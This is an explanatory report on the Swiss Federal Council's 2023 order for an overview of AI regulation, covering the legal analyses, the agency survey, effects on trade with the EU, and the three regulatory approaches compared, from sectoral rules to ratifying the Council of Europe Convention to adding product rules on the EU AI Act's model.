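# The Swiss Federal Council's 2023 mandate for an overview of AI regulation, and what came of it

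## What the Federal Council ordered in November 2023, and how the report was made

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, ordered an overview (in German, *Auslegeordnung*) of possible ways to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The approaches had to be compatible with the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI Convention, both then close to completion. The Federal Council received the overview on 12 February 2025 and decided the same day to ratify the Convention and not to copy the EU's law.

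### The institutions and the two sets of rules

Each of the Federal Council's seven members heads a department, or ministry, but they decide as a body, so a member who wants a new law needs the support of a majority. An office within a department writes the draft, and the Federal Council sends it out for consultation (*Vernehmlassung*), the formal stage at which cantons, parties and interest groups comment. The bill then goes to the two chambers of Parliament, which can amend, pass or reject it. If it passes, citizens can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures. Members of Parliament can also use an interpellation to demand answers from the Federal Council, or a postulate to ask it to examine a matter and report on it. An overview comes before any law is drafted.

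The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Switzerland is a member, though it is not in the EU. Fifty-seven countries took part in negotiating the Council's AI Convention, a treaty between states, and the Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Thomas Schneider, deputy director of Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), chaired the negotiations, according to The Swiss Times' *Council of Europe committee draws up AI agreement with “global reach”* (2024). OFCOM later ran the work on the overview. States that join the Convention must uphold principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and data protection, offer legal remedies, and have ways of assessing the risks and adverse impacts of AI systems, according to OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025). They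 have wide latitude in how they do this. The Convention contains no specific bans and only obliges states to examine whether they need any. Its provisions apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, each state must address the risks in keeping with the treaty's purpose and declare what measures it intends to take. The Convention does not cover national defence or, with some exceptions, research and development.

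The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, is closer to a product safety law. It applies directly to companies and public bodies, without the need for national legislation, and sorts AI systems by risk. It imposes no duties on minimal-risk systems and transparency duties on limited-risk ones. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements before they reach the market, for example on data quality and documentation. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, with some exceptions. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and generally applies from 2 August 2026. It does not bind Switzerland as a state, but Swiss firms must comply if they sell an AI system in the EU or if someone there uses their system's output. OFCOM also points out that the Act protects fundamental rights only indirectly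 and gives individuals few rights of their own.

### From "sufficient in principle" to a review

Before 2023 the Federal Council saw no need for a general law on AI. An interdepartmental working group it had set up in 2018 reported in 2019 that the existing legal framework was in principle sufficient, although certain areas of application needed considerable clarification and action. Seven guidelines followed in 2020 to guide the federal administration's own dealings with AI, but they had no force outside it. *KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, a set of slides by National Councillor Min Li Marti, quotes the Federal Council as repeating in 2022 that no new general legal framework was necessary for the time being. When another member of Parliament asked whether private companies followed the guidelines, the Federal Council replied that it could not judge.

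Under that position, AI was still subject to existing law. The revised Federal Act on Data Protection took effect on 1 September 2023, and that November the federal data protection commissioner reminded users of AI that the act applied directly to them (EDÖB, *Geltendes Datenschutzgesetz ist auf KI direkt anwendbar*, 2023). The dispute was over whether such general laws were enough.

Marti lists sixteen parliamentary requests on AI and related digital questions between January 2021 and March 2023, on subjects from chatbots' false statements to autonomous weapons. One was her own postulate of December 2021 for a report on where automated decision systems needed regulation. The request that mattered most for the overview came from Marcel Dobler, a Liberal (FDP) National Councillor and vice-president of the business-backed association digitalswitzerland. In his postulate of 16 March 2023, he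 asked where law and legal practice on AI had gaps, and whether current practice could address the public's uncertainty. He also asked whether a group of experts from business, science and NGOs should prepare a strategy, and whether the government should plan legislation, with priorities and a timetable. The postulate's title called for clarifying uncertainties and promoting innovation, so the call for a review did not come only from people who wanted to restrain AI.

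The Federal Council's response to Dobler already contained much of the later order. On 30 August 2023, in a reply reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Cottier (23.3930)*, it referred back to its statement on Dobler's postulate. Existing federal bodies, together with all agencies responsible for the legal areas concerned, would analyse the matter and identify the need for action and the options by the end of 2024. The options could include measures for single sectors and, if necessary, measures that apply across all sectors. The law firm Härting summarised the government's answers to Dobler and to related requests in much the same terms. The deadline and most of the participating bodies had therefore been settled almost three months before the November decision. Judging by the published texts, that decision added the requirement of compatibility with the two international instruments,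 a named lead, and a stated next step in 2025.

Albert Rösti, who headed the Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), went further in public than the government had. He told the *NZZ am Sonntag* that Switzerland needed AI regulation and a kind of appeal body, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Councillor Rösti* (2023), which summarised the interview on 12 November. He could imagine adopting the EU's rules, though he thought the question was really global. He also promised his department's assessment by mid-2024. Ten days later, the Federal Council gave DETEC until the end of 2024.

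Outside government, opinion was divided. Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a digital rights group, complained in November 2023 that Switzerland seemed to be waiting for foreign rules that it would then have to follow. It also opposed copying the AI Act, because the EU had designed that law to harmonise its own internal market. The business federation economiesuisse (2023) rejected any AI-specific law, especially one modelled on the EU's, and wanted flexible, targeted adjustments where they proved necessary.

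In 2024 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation based in Zurich and Berlin, led a broad coalition in calling on the Federal Council to act against discrimination by AI. OFCOM cites this appeal, along with Dobler's postulate, as an example of growing calls for legal clarity. In a position paper that November, AlgorithmWatch (2024) treated the ongoing analysis as an opportunity and asked for statutory measures that take account of fundamental rights, democracy and sustainability. Neither the appeal nor the paper can have prompted the Federal Council's order, since the work was already under way.

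### The terms of the mandate

The public record of the order consists of a short press release, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council examining regulatory approaches to AI* (2023), and the account that OFCOM gave in the overview fifteen months later. Together they yield these terms:

- The work had to be open as to its outcome.
- It had to build on existing Swiss law.
- The approaches had to be compatible with both the AI Act and the AI Convention.
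- The overview had to show what regulation was under way in individual sectors.
- It had to take technical standards into account.
- It had to examine the regulatory requirements with a particular focus on fundamental rights.
- It had to assess the financial and institutional implications of each approach.
- The deadline was the end of 2024.
- The result had to give the Federal Council a basis for issuing a concrete mandate for a regulatory proposal in 2025, and for settling who would be responsible.

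The open outcome and the survey of sectors appear only in OFCOM's account. The press release has neither, though nothing in it contradicts them.

"Compatible" is the least precise word in the order. Its meaning is fairly clear for the Convention, because a state that ratifies a treaty has to meet its obligations. The AI Act places no obligations on Switzerland, so a Swiss law could be compatible with it either by reproducing its rules or by not hindering firms that follow them. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) used softer wording in its legal study for the overview, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), writing that the approaches had to *take account* of the two texts. On that reading, an approach that borrowed nothing from the AI Act could still fulfil the mandate, provided someone had considered the consequences.

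The Swiss Federal Council had announced a mandate for an AI regulation proposal, meaning an instruction to a department to start drafting. Under Swiss procedure, a consultation and passage through Parliament would still follow. The FOJ was more cautious still and wrote of a mandate for a *possible* bill. The term is easy to misread, and the law firm Homburger told its clients in *Swiss Federal Council Launches AI Regulatory Regime Review* (2023) that the government intended to issue the proposal itself in 2025.

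The sources also differ on who received the order. The press release names only DETEC, while the overview says the mandate went to both DETEC, acting through OFCOM, and the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), acting through its Europe Division. OFCOM's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise lists both departments. The difference seems minor, because the press release itself names OFCOM and the Europe Division as joint leads of the project.

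### How the offices did the work

The government used an existing body, the Interdepartmental Coordination Group on EU Digital Policy, rather than creating a new commission. The group comprises around 25 federal agencies and is led jointly by OFCOM and the FDFA's Europe Division. A core team within it steered the project, made up of OFCOM, the FOJ, and the FDFA's Europe Division and Directorate of International Law. OFCOM also provided the secretariat. The group was well suited to a question about compatibility with an EU law because it already dealt with EU digital policy, and it was large enough to include the agencies that supervise individual sectors from the beginning.

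The overview drew on three baseline analyses. The FOJ led the legal analysis, which is 184 pages long, compared with 37 for the overview. OFCOM, the Directorate of International Law and the federal intellectual property institute contributed chapters or parts of chapters. The legal analysis started from the premise that the need for legislation should be reassessed, because AI had spread through the public and private sectors since the 2019 report and international texts now existed. Between spring and autumn 2024, OFCOM, with support from the FDFA, compared regulation in 20 countries. OFCOM also prepared the sectoral study, published under its German initials, BAKOM. For that study, it sent federal bodies an online questionnaire about their regulatory plans.

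People outside the federal administration had several chances to be heard in 2024:

- Throughout the year OFCOM reported on progress and took input at meetings of the Plateforme Tripartite, a forum on digital governance that is open to anyone interested and in which representatives of about ten cantons are active.
- In May the Economic Policy Commission, an advisory body outside Parliament, discussed AI regulation together with the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs.
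- On 5 June the subject dominated much of the Swiss Internet Governance Forum.
- On 11 September Rösti invited experts from business, academia and civil society to discuss possible approaches.
- On 26 September federal officials exchanged views with the Conference of Cantonal Governments.

None of this was a formal consultation, which requires a draft law to comment on. The FOJ had closed its analysis on 31 August, before the last two meetings, so the experts and the cantonal governments could still influence the choice of approach but had little influence on the legal groundwork.

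### Delivery, cut-off dates and scope

The overview was due by the end of 2024 and was delivered on 12 February 2025, about six weeks late. economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, published the same day, calls it long-awaited. The delay had little practical effect. The government's legislative plan for 2023–2027 called for a fundamental decision on AI regulation in the first half of that period, which ran until late 2025, and the government could still order a bill during 2025.

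The age of the evidence is a serious limitation, since the legal findings were more than five months old on the day of the decision. The legal analysis covers developments up to 31 August 2024, and the overview as a whole covers them up to autumn 2024. The lawyers also had little time with the final texts. In August 2023 the Federal Council had insisted, in the reply published by datenrecht.ch, that a proper analysis of the AI Act could begin only once a final text existed. The EU published that text on 12 July 2024, seven weeks before the FOJ's cut-off, although the main content had been known since the spring. The FOJ's findings on gaps in Swiss law are therefore best read as a first survey. The FOJ says it concentrated on the most important legal challenges because of the short deadline and could not always determine clearly whether legislation was necessary. In many cases, it expected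 that further study would have to settle the open questions.

OFCOM also limited the overview to legal and regulatory questions. It left out education, infrastructure, security and sustainability, although AlgorithmWatch had wanted the government to consider sustainability. The overview describes the possible approaches only in rough outline.

The exclusion of cantonal and communal law has the largest consequences for the Convention. The cantons run most of Switzerland's schools and police forces, and the treaty applies directly to public authorities like them. The FOJ explains that if Switzerland ratifies, the Confederation, the cantons or both will have to implement each obligation, depending on who has competence in the field. In data protection, for example, federal law covers private companies and federal bodies, while the cantons legislate for their own authorities. The Federal Council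 left it to the 26 cantons to determine how much they would have to change.

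## What the analyses found about Swiss law, federal agencies and trade with the EU

OFCOM concluded from the baseline analyses that Switzerland needed to act on AI regulation, but the evidence for this was uneven. The FOJ found specific gaps in federal law, though it judged the law mainly against a treaty that Switzerland had not yet joined. Most of the federal agencies that answered a survey wanted rules that apply across sectors. There was also a real problem for trade with the EU, but nobody had measured its size, and the EU has since changed the rules that caused it.

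### Gaps measured against the AI Convention

The FOJ assessed federal law against the AI Convention because the treaty would bind Switzerland after ratification and identifies the main legal problems that AI raises for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The office checked article by article whether federal law already met each obligation. The table shows the provisions that OFCOM singled out in its summary.

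| Article | What it asks of states | Swiss federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Protect democratic processes and the rule of law | Appears sufficient |
| 19 | Consult the public on important questions about AI | Appears sufficient |
| 8 | Ensure transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risk | Falls short |
| 13 | Enable supervised environments for testing AI | Falls short |
| 14 | Give people the information and the means to contest decisions | Falls short |
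| 15 | Provide procedural safeguards, such as notice that one is dealing with an AI system | Falls short |
| 16 | Identify, assess and reduce the risks and adverse impacts of AI systems | No general counterpart |
| 26 | Set up effective oversight of compliance | No general counterpart |

Switzerland would need new legal bases for Articles 16 and 26, although it already has some relevant rules. The Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP), for instance, requires an impact assessment for some kinds of data processing, but it does not deal with the risks of AI systems as such.

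The FADP's transparency rules are also narrow. Article 21 requires that people be told when a decision about them was fully automated. The sectoral study, BAKOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), describes, for example, a planned change to federal personnel law that would allow software to assess job applicants, partly by checking social networks such as LinkedIn. According to the draft explanation of the bill, even an automated rejection before the first interview would not count as a fully automated decision, because it has no legal consequence and does not seriously affect the applicant. On that reading, Article 21 would not oblige the government to tell applicants that their rejection was automated. The federal personnel office assessed the risks and found that the software could make errors or discriminate.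 Its remedies included applying the EU's AI Act by analogy, especially the rules on technical documentation.

The FOJ found that the Convention would apply to private firms only where fundamental rights have a direct or indirect horizontal effect, meaning an effect between private parties. Fundamental rights mainly protect individuals against the state. A right has a direct horizontal effect if one private party can enforce it against another without further legislation. The usual Swiss example is the constitutional right of women and men to equal pay for work of equal value. The effect is indirect if the right operates between private parties only through a rule of private law, such as the ban on sex discrimination in the Gender Equality Act.

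That limit matters because Switzerland has no general law against discrimination by private parties. The Convention covers an employer whose hiring software disadvantages women, because a rule of private law already applies. It is less clear whether it covers a company whose software disadvantages customers for a reason other than sex.

Although the Convention gives states wide latitude, industry self-regulation without any government measures would probably not meet Switzerland's obligations, according to OFCOM's summary. A voluntary code could be part of Switzerland's response, but the state has the duty to address private-sector risks.

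The FOJ wrote in its summary that changes to Swiss law would be necessary for ratification of the Convention and, more generally, to meet the challenges of AI. It also found that existing law applies to AI in full and would already implement part of the Convention. Moving closer to the AI Act would be a much larger undertaking, because Swiss law lacks the Act's risk categories and detailed duties.

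### Copyright, liability, employment and crime

In other areas of law, the FOJ mostly found existing rules adequate. Copyright was the main exception. Developers often train generative AI on protected works, and lawyers disagree over whether copyright law covers such training. If it does, OFCOM expected legislators to have to find a workable way for developers to obtain training data lawfully. If it does not, they would have to consider whether to protect authors' interests by other means. The government had already raised AI in a 2023 consultation on a new right for media companies, but most respondents opposed regulating the copyright aspects of AI at that stage. The FOJ saw no current need for new patent rules.

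Swiss liability law relies on broad general clauses that courts can apply to new technology. Strict liability and compulsory insurance already cover road traffic and aviation, including self-driving cars and drones. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive could have made it easier for injured people to enforce claims, but OFCOM saw little use in adopting it without also aligning with the AI Act, and called the directive's future uncertain. On 11 February 2025, the day before the Federal Council received the overview, the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal. With or without the directive, the Swiss Product Liability Act needs modernising, and not only because of AI.

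AI that evaluates staff or influences hiring raises problems of transparency, discrimination and data protection. OFCOM saw a need to legislate on some points, but preferred a general framework because the same problems arise outside employment. Criminal law covers people who use AI to commit intentional offences well. Dividing responsibility between the manufacturer and the user of an opaque system is harder, but detailed duties of care, like those planned for automated driving, could make the outcome more predictable.

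Data protection law also appeared sufficient for the time being, but AI makes its basic distinction between personal and non-personal data harder to apply. An AI system can combine data sets to infer personal information from data that was not personal. It is then unclear what people have consented to and for what purpose.

### What the federal agencies wanted

OFCOM surveyed 66 federal bodies between 11 and 28 March 2024 and received 41 responses. Eighty per cent of respondents saw a need for cross-sector regulation because they considered the sectoral approach alone insufficient. The yes-or-no question, which OFCOM reproduces in an annex, had no "don't know" option, so the only other answer was that the sectoral approach was enough.

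The agencies gave several reasons in their written comments:

- Separate laws could not regulate every sector adequately and at the same time.
- Common requirements would give more legal certainty and prevent sectors from drifting apart.
- Any rules had to be compatible with EU law.
- A shared approach would make better use of scarce staff and expertise.

The federal agencies wanted to keep sectoral rules but address their common problems together, particularly on transparency, data protection and discrimination. Some sectors were already working on their own rules. Road traffic had gone furthest, with years of work on automated driving, while the energy and finance authorities were still examining what they needed. The federal police had written provisions on responsible AI into the contract for a new fingerprint system.

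The result is good evidence that the officials who would have to write and apply sectoral rules saw the limits of working alone, but weaker evidence for any particular law. Eighty per cent of 41 is about 33 agencies, or half of those OFCOM approached, and the agencies that did not reply may have cared less about the subject. OFCOM let each agency decide what counted as AI. The respondents included the FOJ, the FDFA's European affairs directorate and two divisions of OFCOM, all parts of offices running the project. Most agencies were only beginning to think about the subject. The question did not mention cost, the Convention or the AI Act, so a "yes" cannot count as support for either instrument.

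A separate survey that spring covered the government's 2020 guidelines on AI. OFCOM found that officials knew the guidelines and considered them easy to understand, but that they were too general to have much influence on specific projects. Just over a third of respondents wanted changes, mainly more detail.

### Twenty countries without a common model

For each of the 20 countries, OFCOM examined the content, application, scope, status and governance of AI regulation. It found no dominant approach. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred sectoral rules, while the EU, Brazil, Canada and South Korea had chosen or were preparing laws that apply across sectors. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for private companies. Most of the countries, unlike Switzerland, had a national AI strategy or action plan. OFCOM thought the EU's risk-based approach was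 spreading, and cited the Brazilian and Canadian bills.

Six of the 20 countries are EU members subject to the same AI Act, so the sample contains fewer independent choices than its size suggests. It also aged quickly. OFCOM described the position in autumn 2024, and events had overtaken parts of the description by the time the overview came out in February 2025:

- OFCOM named the United States as a country with binding AI-specific instruments. President Trump revoked the best known of these, his predecessor's executive order on AI, on 20 January 2025.
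- Canada's bill died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025.
- South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026.
- Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

OFCOM's main finding, that countries regulate AI in very different ways, still holds after these changes. Its claim about the spread of the EU's approach is now weaker, because one of its two examples no longer applies and the EU itself has postponed and scaled back its rules.

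### The double assessment and the EU's new timetable

For Swiss exporters, the AI Act matters largely because of the agreement on mutual recognition of conformity assessments (MRA). The MRA lets a manufacturer have a product assessed once, in Switzerland or the EU, and sell it in both markets. It covers about two thirds of Swiss–EU trade in industrial products by value. According to OFCOM, the AI Act affects products containing AI in 12 of the MRA's 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices.

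Consider a Swiss packaging machine with an AI camera system that detects people and stops the machine before it can injure them. Suppose that the machine is of a type that an independent body must assess. Under the MRA, a Swiss body can do this according to Swiss rules, which the EU recognises as equivalent, and the manufacturer needs no representative in the EU. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, classed the camera system as high-risk, and the MRA does not cover the AI Act. Alongside the existing assessment, the manufacturer would therefore have had to:

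1. have a body in the EU assess the AI under the AI Act;
2. appoint an authorised representative in the EU for the AI aspects;
3. put the importer's address on the packaging.

OFCOM was worried about this double assessment. It does not arise for less risky products whose manufacturers can declare conformity themselves, because the AI Act does not treat the AI in those products as high-risk.

OFCOM expected the extra burden from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the rules for other high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final parliamentary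 vote in June 2026 as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendment came into force on 27 July.

Following the EU's harmonised standards is the easiest route to the market, because companies that do so can presume that they comply with the law. However, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards by October 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

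Besides changing the date, the amendment moved machinery, including the packaging machine, from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law itself. In principle, a manufacturer will therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. EUROGIP adds that the European Commission must still write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

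The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this solution leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The machinery law's general safety requirements still apply, but Swiss manufacturers cannot yet know exactly which AI requirements their machines will have to meet.

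The double assessment will still apply to lifts, toys, medical devices and several other kinds of product. OFCOM's count of 12 sectors was too high even in 2024, because it included motor vehicles and agricultural tractors, which were in Section B from the start. Machinery has since been removed as well, which leaves nine. Two further changes may reduce the effect on these sectors. The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI meant only for convenience or better performance does not count as having a safety function. Manufacturers can also keep selling a model that was lawfully on the EU market before the new rules apply, unless they significantly change its design.

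To avoid the double assessment altogether, Switzerland would have to adapt its product rules to the AI Act in the sectors concerned, and the two sides would have to extend the MRA to AI. OFCOM wrote that the MRA could be extended only after a wider package of Swiss–EU agreements came into force, in 2028 at the earliest. Negotiators concluded the package in December 2024, and the Federal Council opened a consultation on it in June 2025. The package also needs Parliament's approval and may face a popular vote. When OFCOM wrote, Swiss exporters faced a gap of at least several months between the start of the EU's new requirements and any extension of the MRA. Now that the EU has postponed those requirements, the extension could take effect at the same time as they do, provided that the package enters into force early in 2028 and both sides then act quickly.

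Machinery has a more immediate problem, because the EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. If the MRA is not up to date by then, the maker of the packaging machine could lose recognition for the whole machine, whether or not it contains AI. OFCOM warned that the EU could treat machinery as it has treated medical devices. The EU has refused to update the MRA for medical devices since its new rules took effect in May 2021, because it was dissatisfied with progress in the wider negotiations. Swiss manufacturers have needed an EU assessment and an EU representative ever since.

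### The missing economic figures

OFCOM could explain how the AI Act would hinder exports but not how much this would cost, and it did not estimate how many Swiss products would need a second assessment or what each one would cost. It had no reliable figures on the size or importance of the Swiss AI market and could not collect any within the limits of the project. The two-thirds figure covers all industrial products under the MRA, most of which may contain no high-risk AI, so it is at best an upper limit.

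OFCOM also sent companies a questionnaire about the AI Act's effects and received very few replies. It thought this was because the subject was new, since the Act was still being phased in and firms had little experience of it. OFCOM learned about business opinion mainly from meetings, where the people with the strongest interest in regulation were probably over-represented.

Participants in those meetings were generally critical of adopting the AI Act in full. Some feared bureaucracy and preferred selective changes to existing laws. Many advised waiting to see how EU member states applied the Act. Some also wanted to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go beyond them. OFCOM found no single position among Swiss businesses.

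## The three approaches the report compared

The second part of the overview sets out three approaches. Switzerland could continue to regulate AI sector by sector, ratify the AI Convention, or ratify it and also adopt product rules modelled on the AI Act. Each approach includes the one before it, so work on sectoral rules would continue in every case.

### The objectives and an example

OFCOM judged the approaches against three objectives:

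- **Innovation:** Regulation should give companies and researchers room to develop where necessary, secure their access to markets, and keep barriers to imports low.
- **Fundamental rights, including economic freedom:** Protection should keep pace with the technology.
- **Public trust:** AI systems should be reliable, decisions that involve AI should be suitably transparent and explainable, and people should be able to use AI competently.

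Economic freedom is the constitutional right to pursue a trade or business. Because the second objective includes it, a company facing new duties can appeal to that objective as well as the first. According to the FOJ's legal analysis, AI duties on private companies generally require an act of Parliament if they affect this freedom. OFCOM called the objectives complementary and did not rank them, although a duty to explain decisions, for example, may increase trust while costing companies money. It also set no measurable targets, so its assessments are based on judgement.

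OFCOM treated direct support for innovation separately, because existing funding would continue under any approach. It suggested examining regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules, but warned that these can give participants an unfair advantage. The law firm VISCHER is more sceptical, writing in *Switzerland* (2025) that sandboxes have little practical relevance and that supervisory authorities regularly lack the expertise and courage needed for them.

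To compare the approaches, suppose that a private retailer in Switzerland buys software that ranks job applications, and a personnel officer invites the ten highest-ranked applicants to an interview. This example does not come from the overview, so the consequences described below are inferred from OFCOM's general descriptions and the FOJ's legal work. The practice is realistic. The FOJ cites a survey of large Swiss companies, last conducted in 2020, in which about two thirds used software of this general kind to manage staff. Recruitment was among the most common uses, at 39 per cent, though not all of the tools would count as AI.

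Existing law limits what the retailer can do. The Code of Obligations allows employers to process data to assess whether someone is suitable for a job, and the FADP requires the processing to be proportionate. However, the FADP's duty to inform people about automated decisions does not apply, because a person makes the final choice. The FOJ found that each relevant rule covers only part of the problem and uses its own concept, such as "high-risk profiling". A system may therefore fall under several rules or none.

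### Continuing sector by sector

Under the first approach, Switzerland would not ratify the Convention, and the Federal Council would propose no general AI rules for the time being. Each federal agency would decide what its sector needed. New rules could bind public bodies, private companies or both, and range from internal guidelines to acts of Parliament. Existing supervisors, such as the financial market authority FINMA, would take on any extra work. The federal government would coordinate work on common problems only through the usual consultations.

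OFCOM thought the main advantages were that agencies could address problems directly where they arose and that light regulation would leave businesses plenty of leeway. But it expected the agencies to reach different solutions to the same problems, which companies would find hard to implement. Legal certainty would improve only in individual sectors, and protection of fundamental rights might come too late or not go far enough. OFCOM also thought unclear rules on how AI reaches decisions would damage public trust.

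Nothing would change for the retailer unless legislators amended employment or data protection law. The first approach would not include the general AI rules that the FOJ believes could address many of the problems in employment. In December 2023, National Councillor Barbara Gysi filed a motion to give employees more information and a greater say when employers use AI, but it would do little for applicants, who are not yet employees.

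The retailer's software might still improve. VISCHER expects Swiss companies to buy products also made for the EU market, which will therefore have to comply with the AI Act. But better software would not give Swiss applicants a right to know that it had ranked them.

### Ratifying the AI Convention

Ratification would require new Swiss rules on transparency, risk and impact assessment, and oversight. These would apply to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. In *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, the law firm CMS expects public bodies to write the Convention's obligations into their contracts with AI suppliers. The Convention would affect other private companies only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties. The FOJ gives the example of a robotic mower that cuts only half the lawn, which is normally a warranty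 issue, not a fundamental rights issue.

OFCOM expected ratification to show the public that the government took the risks seriously, bring protection up to the international standard, and improve Switzerland's standing as a reliable trading partner. It also expected a coordinated approach to leave fewer gaps between sectors and reduce the work of legislating. OFCOM described two variants, which differ mainly in how much they would require of private companies.

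| | Minimum implementation | More extensive implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Could list AI systems that the state uses | Could also list private companies' systems |
| Impact assessments | Could apply to public bodies and a limited circle of private ones, in less detail | Could apply to more private bodies, in more detail, possibly with confirmation by an authority |
| Protection against discrimination | Possible further measures, but no extension of fundamental rights | Possible new rights and duties, including stronger protection against discrimination by private parties |
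| Supervisory powers | Existing authorities could investigate, but would gain no new powers to issue decisions or impose sanctions | Authorities could also issue decisions or impose sanctions |
| Coordination | An existing agency or a network of existing bodies | Possibly a new coordination office |

Almost all the entries are possibilities rather than proposals. The choice between the variants would not be final. The Convention allows a state to change its approach to the private sector at any time, so Switzerland could start with the minimum and extend it later.

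Even minimum implementation could require the retailer to tell applicants that software had ranked them, because OFCOM suggested extending the FADP's duty to inform to partly automated decisions. When a decision is fully automated, present law also lets people state their point of view and ask for a person to review the decision. OFCOM did not explain what such a review would add if a person had already made the decision.

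It is also unclear whether the retailer would have to do an impact assessment, because OFCOM did not define the "limited circle" of private bodies. The FADP's existing impact assessment does not directly cover discrimination, especially in the private sector. The Convention requires more, according to the FOJ's workshop factsheets, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). Risk management must cover a system's whole life, including regular reassessment, and take account of the views of those affected. It may also include testing before first use. The retailer might, for instance, have to check whether the software ranks equally qualified women below men, and repeat the check after a major update.

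Supervision under the minimum variant could be uneven. The data protection commissioner can already order a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment, under threat of a fine of up to CHF 250,000, and can stop data processing. OFCOM said existing authorities would keep their powers, so the commissioner could still act against the retailer for breaking data protection law, but might only be able to investigate a breach of the new AI duties.

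With more extensive implementation, the retailer would be more likely to need an impact assessment and might have to register the software. An authority could penalise the retailer for breaking the new rules. Applicants might also gain protection against discrimination on grounds that private law now covers only in part, such as age. VISCHER does not expect a general duty for private companies to report their AI systems, which it thinks would go too far. It thinks the government will probably propose a duty to document some high-risk uses, such as employers' AI assessments.

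### Adding product rules on the EU's model

The third approach would combine ratification with a comprehensive product law, probably as a separate act. The law would bind providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Its risk categories and any bans would have to mirror those of the AI Act, with similar duties for high-risk systems. OFCOM left open whether the bodies supervising the Convention's requirements should also supervise products.

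The main benefit would be easier access to the EU market, if the two sides also extended the MRA to AI. Companies would have uniform rules, and a Swiss product that unexpectedly ended up in the EU would in principle already meet the AI Act's requirements. But OFCOM expected regulation to be almost as dense as in an EU member state, which could hold back the economy somewhat. Even companies that sold only in Switzerland would have to comply, and OFCOM could not estimate how many products this would affect. Imports from countries that did not follow the AI Act would probably face new barriers.

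This approach gives the clearest answer for the retailer, because the AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The supplier would have most of the duties. The retailer would normally be a deployer, but would take on a provider's duties if it substantially modified the software or changed its purpose. The AI Act also bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so a Swiss copy would have to include that ban. Applicants would get most of their individual rights from the rules implementing the Convention, not from the product law.

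The retailer would gain nothing in trade from these extra duties, because it exports no AI and hiring software falls under none of the MRA's product sectors. VISCHER also questions how much exporters would benefit. They would face two assessments only if Switzerland required one too, and VISCHER expects no Swiss assessment for AI alone. It adds that most companies entering the EU market will not offer high-risk AI. The objection is reasonable for stand-alone software, but less so for lifts or medical devices, which may already need an assessment for risks unrelated to AI.

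### The missing estimate of costs

The Federal Council had asked for the financial implications of each approach, but OFCOM wrote that the approaches were still too general for a serious estimate. It assumed that the first approach would cost the least because it created no new coordinating or institutional tasks. That is plausible for the federal budget but less certain for the economy as a whole, because OFCOM also expected this approach to create additional legislative work and leave companies with divergent rules.

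OFCOM gave cost figures only for the third approach, and took them from the EU's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act. The EU had estimated total compliance costs of EUR 100 million to 500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI. Compliance assessments could add another 2–5 per cent. For a developer that invested CHF 1 million in a high-risk system, the upper ends of the two ranges would total CHF 100,000.

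These figures give little indication of the cost to Switzerland. The totals cover the whole EU, and OFCOM could not apply the percentages to Switzerland because it had no figure for Swiss investment in high-risk AI. The estimate also dates from the original proposal, three years before the EU adopted the final text. OFCOM noted that companies already subject to the AI Act would probably have no additional costs under the third approach. It gave no figures for either variant of ratification. Swiss law requires an estimate of the costs to companies once there is a specific proposal, so the government postponed this part of the mandate until the drafting stage.

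### Compatibility with both instruments

The mandate did not define "compatible", so whether an approach qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the word. All three approaches qualify if Swiss law only has to avoid hindering companies that follow foreign rules. If Switzerland must be able to meet the Convention's obligations, the first approach fails because of the gaps the FOJ had found. OFCOM could still include it as the baseline, especially since the mandate did not prescribe an outcome. The first approach also makes each sector responsible for its own compatibility with EU and international rules, although a federal act requires technical regulations to avoid creating trade barriers.

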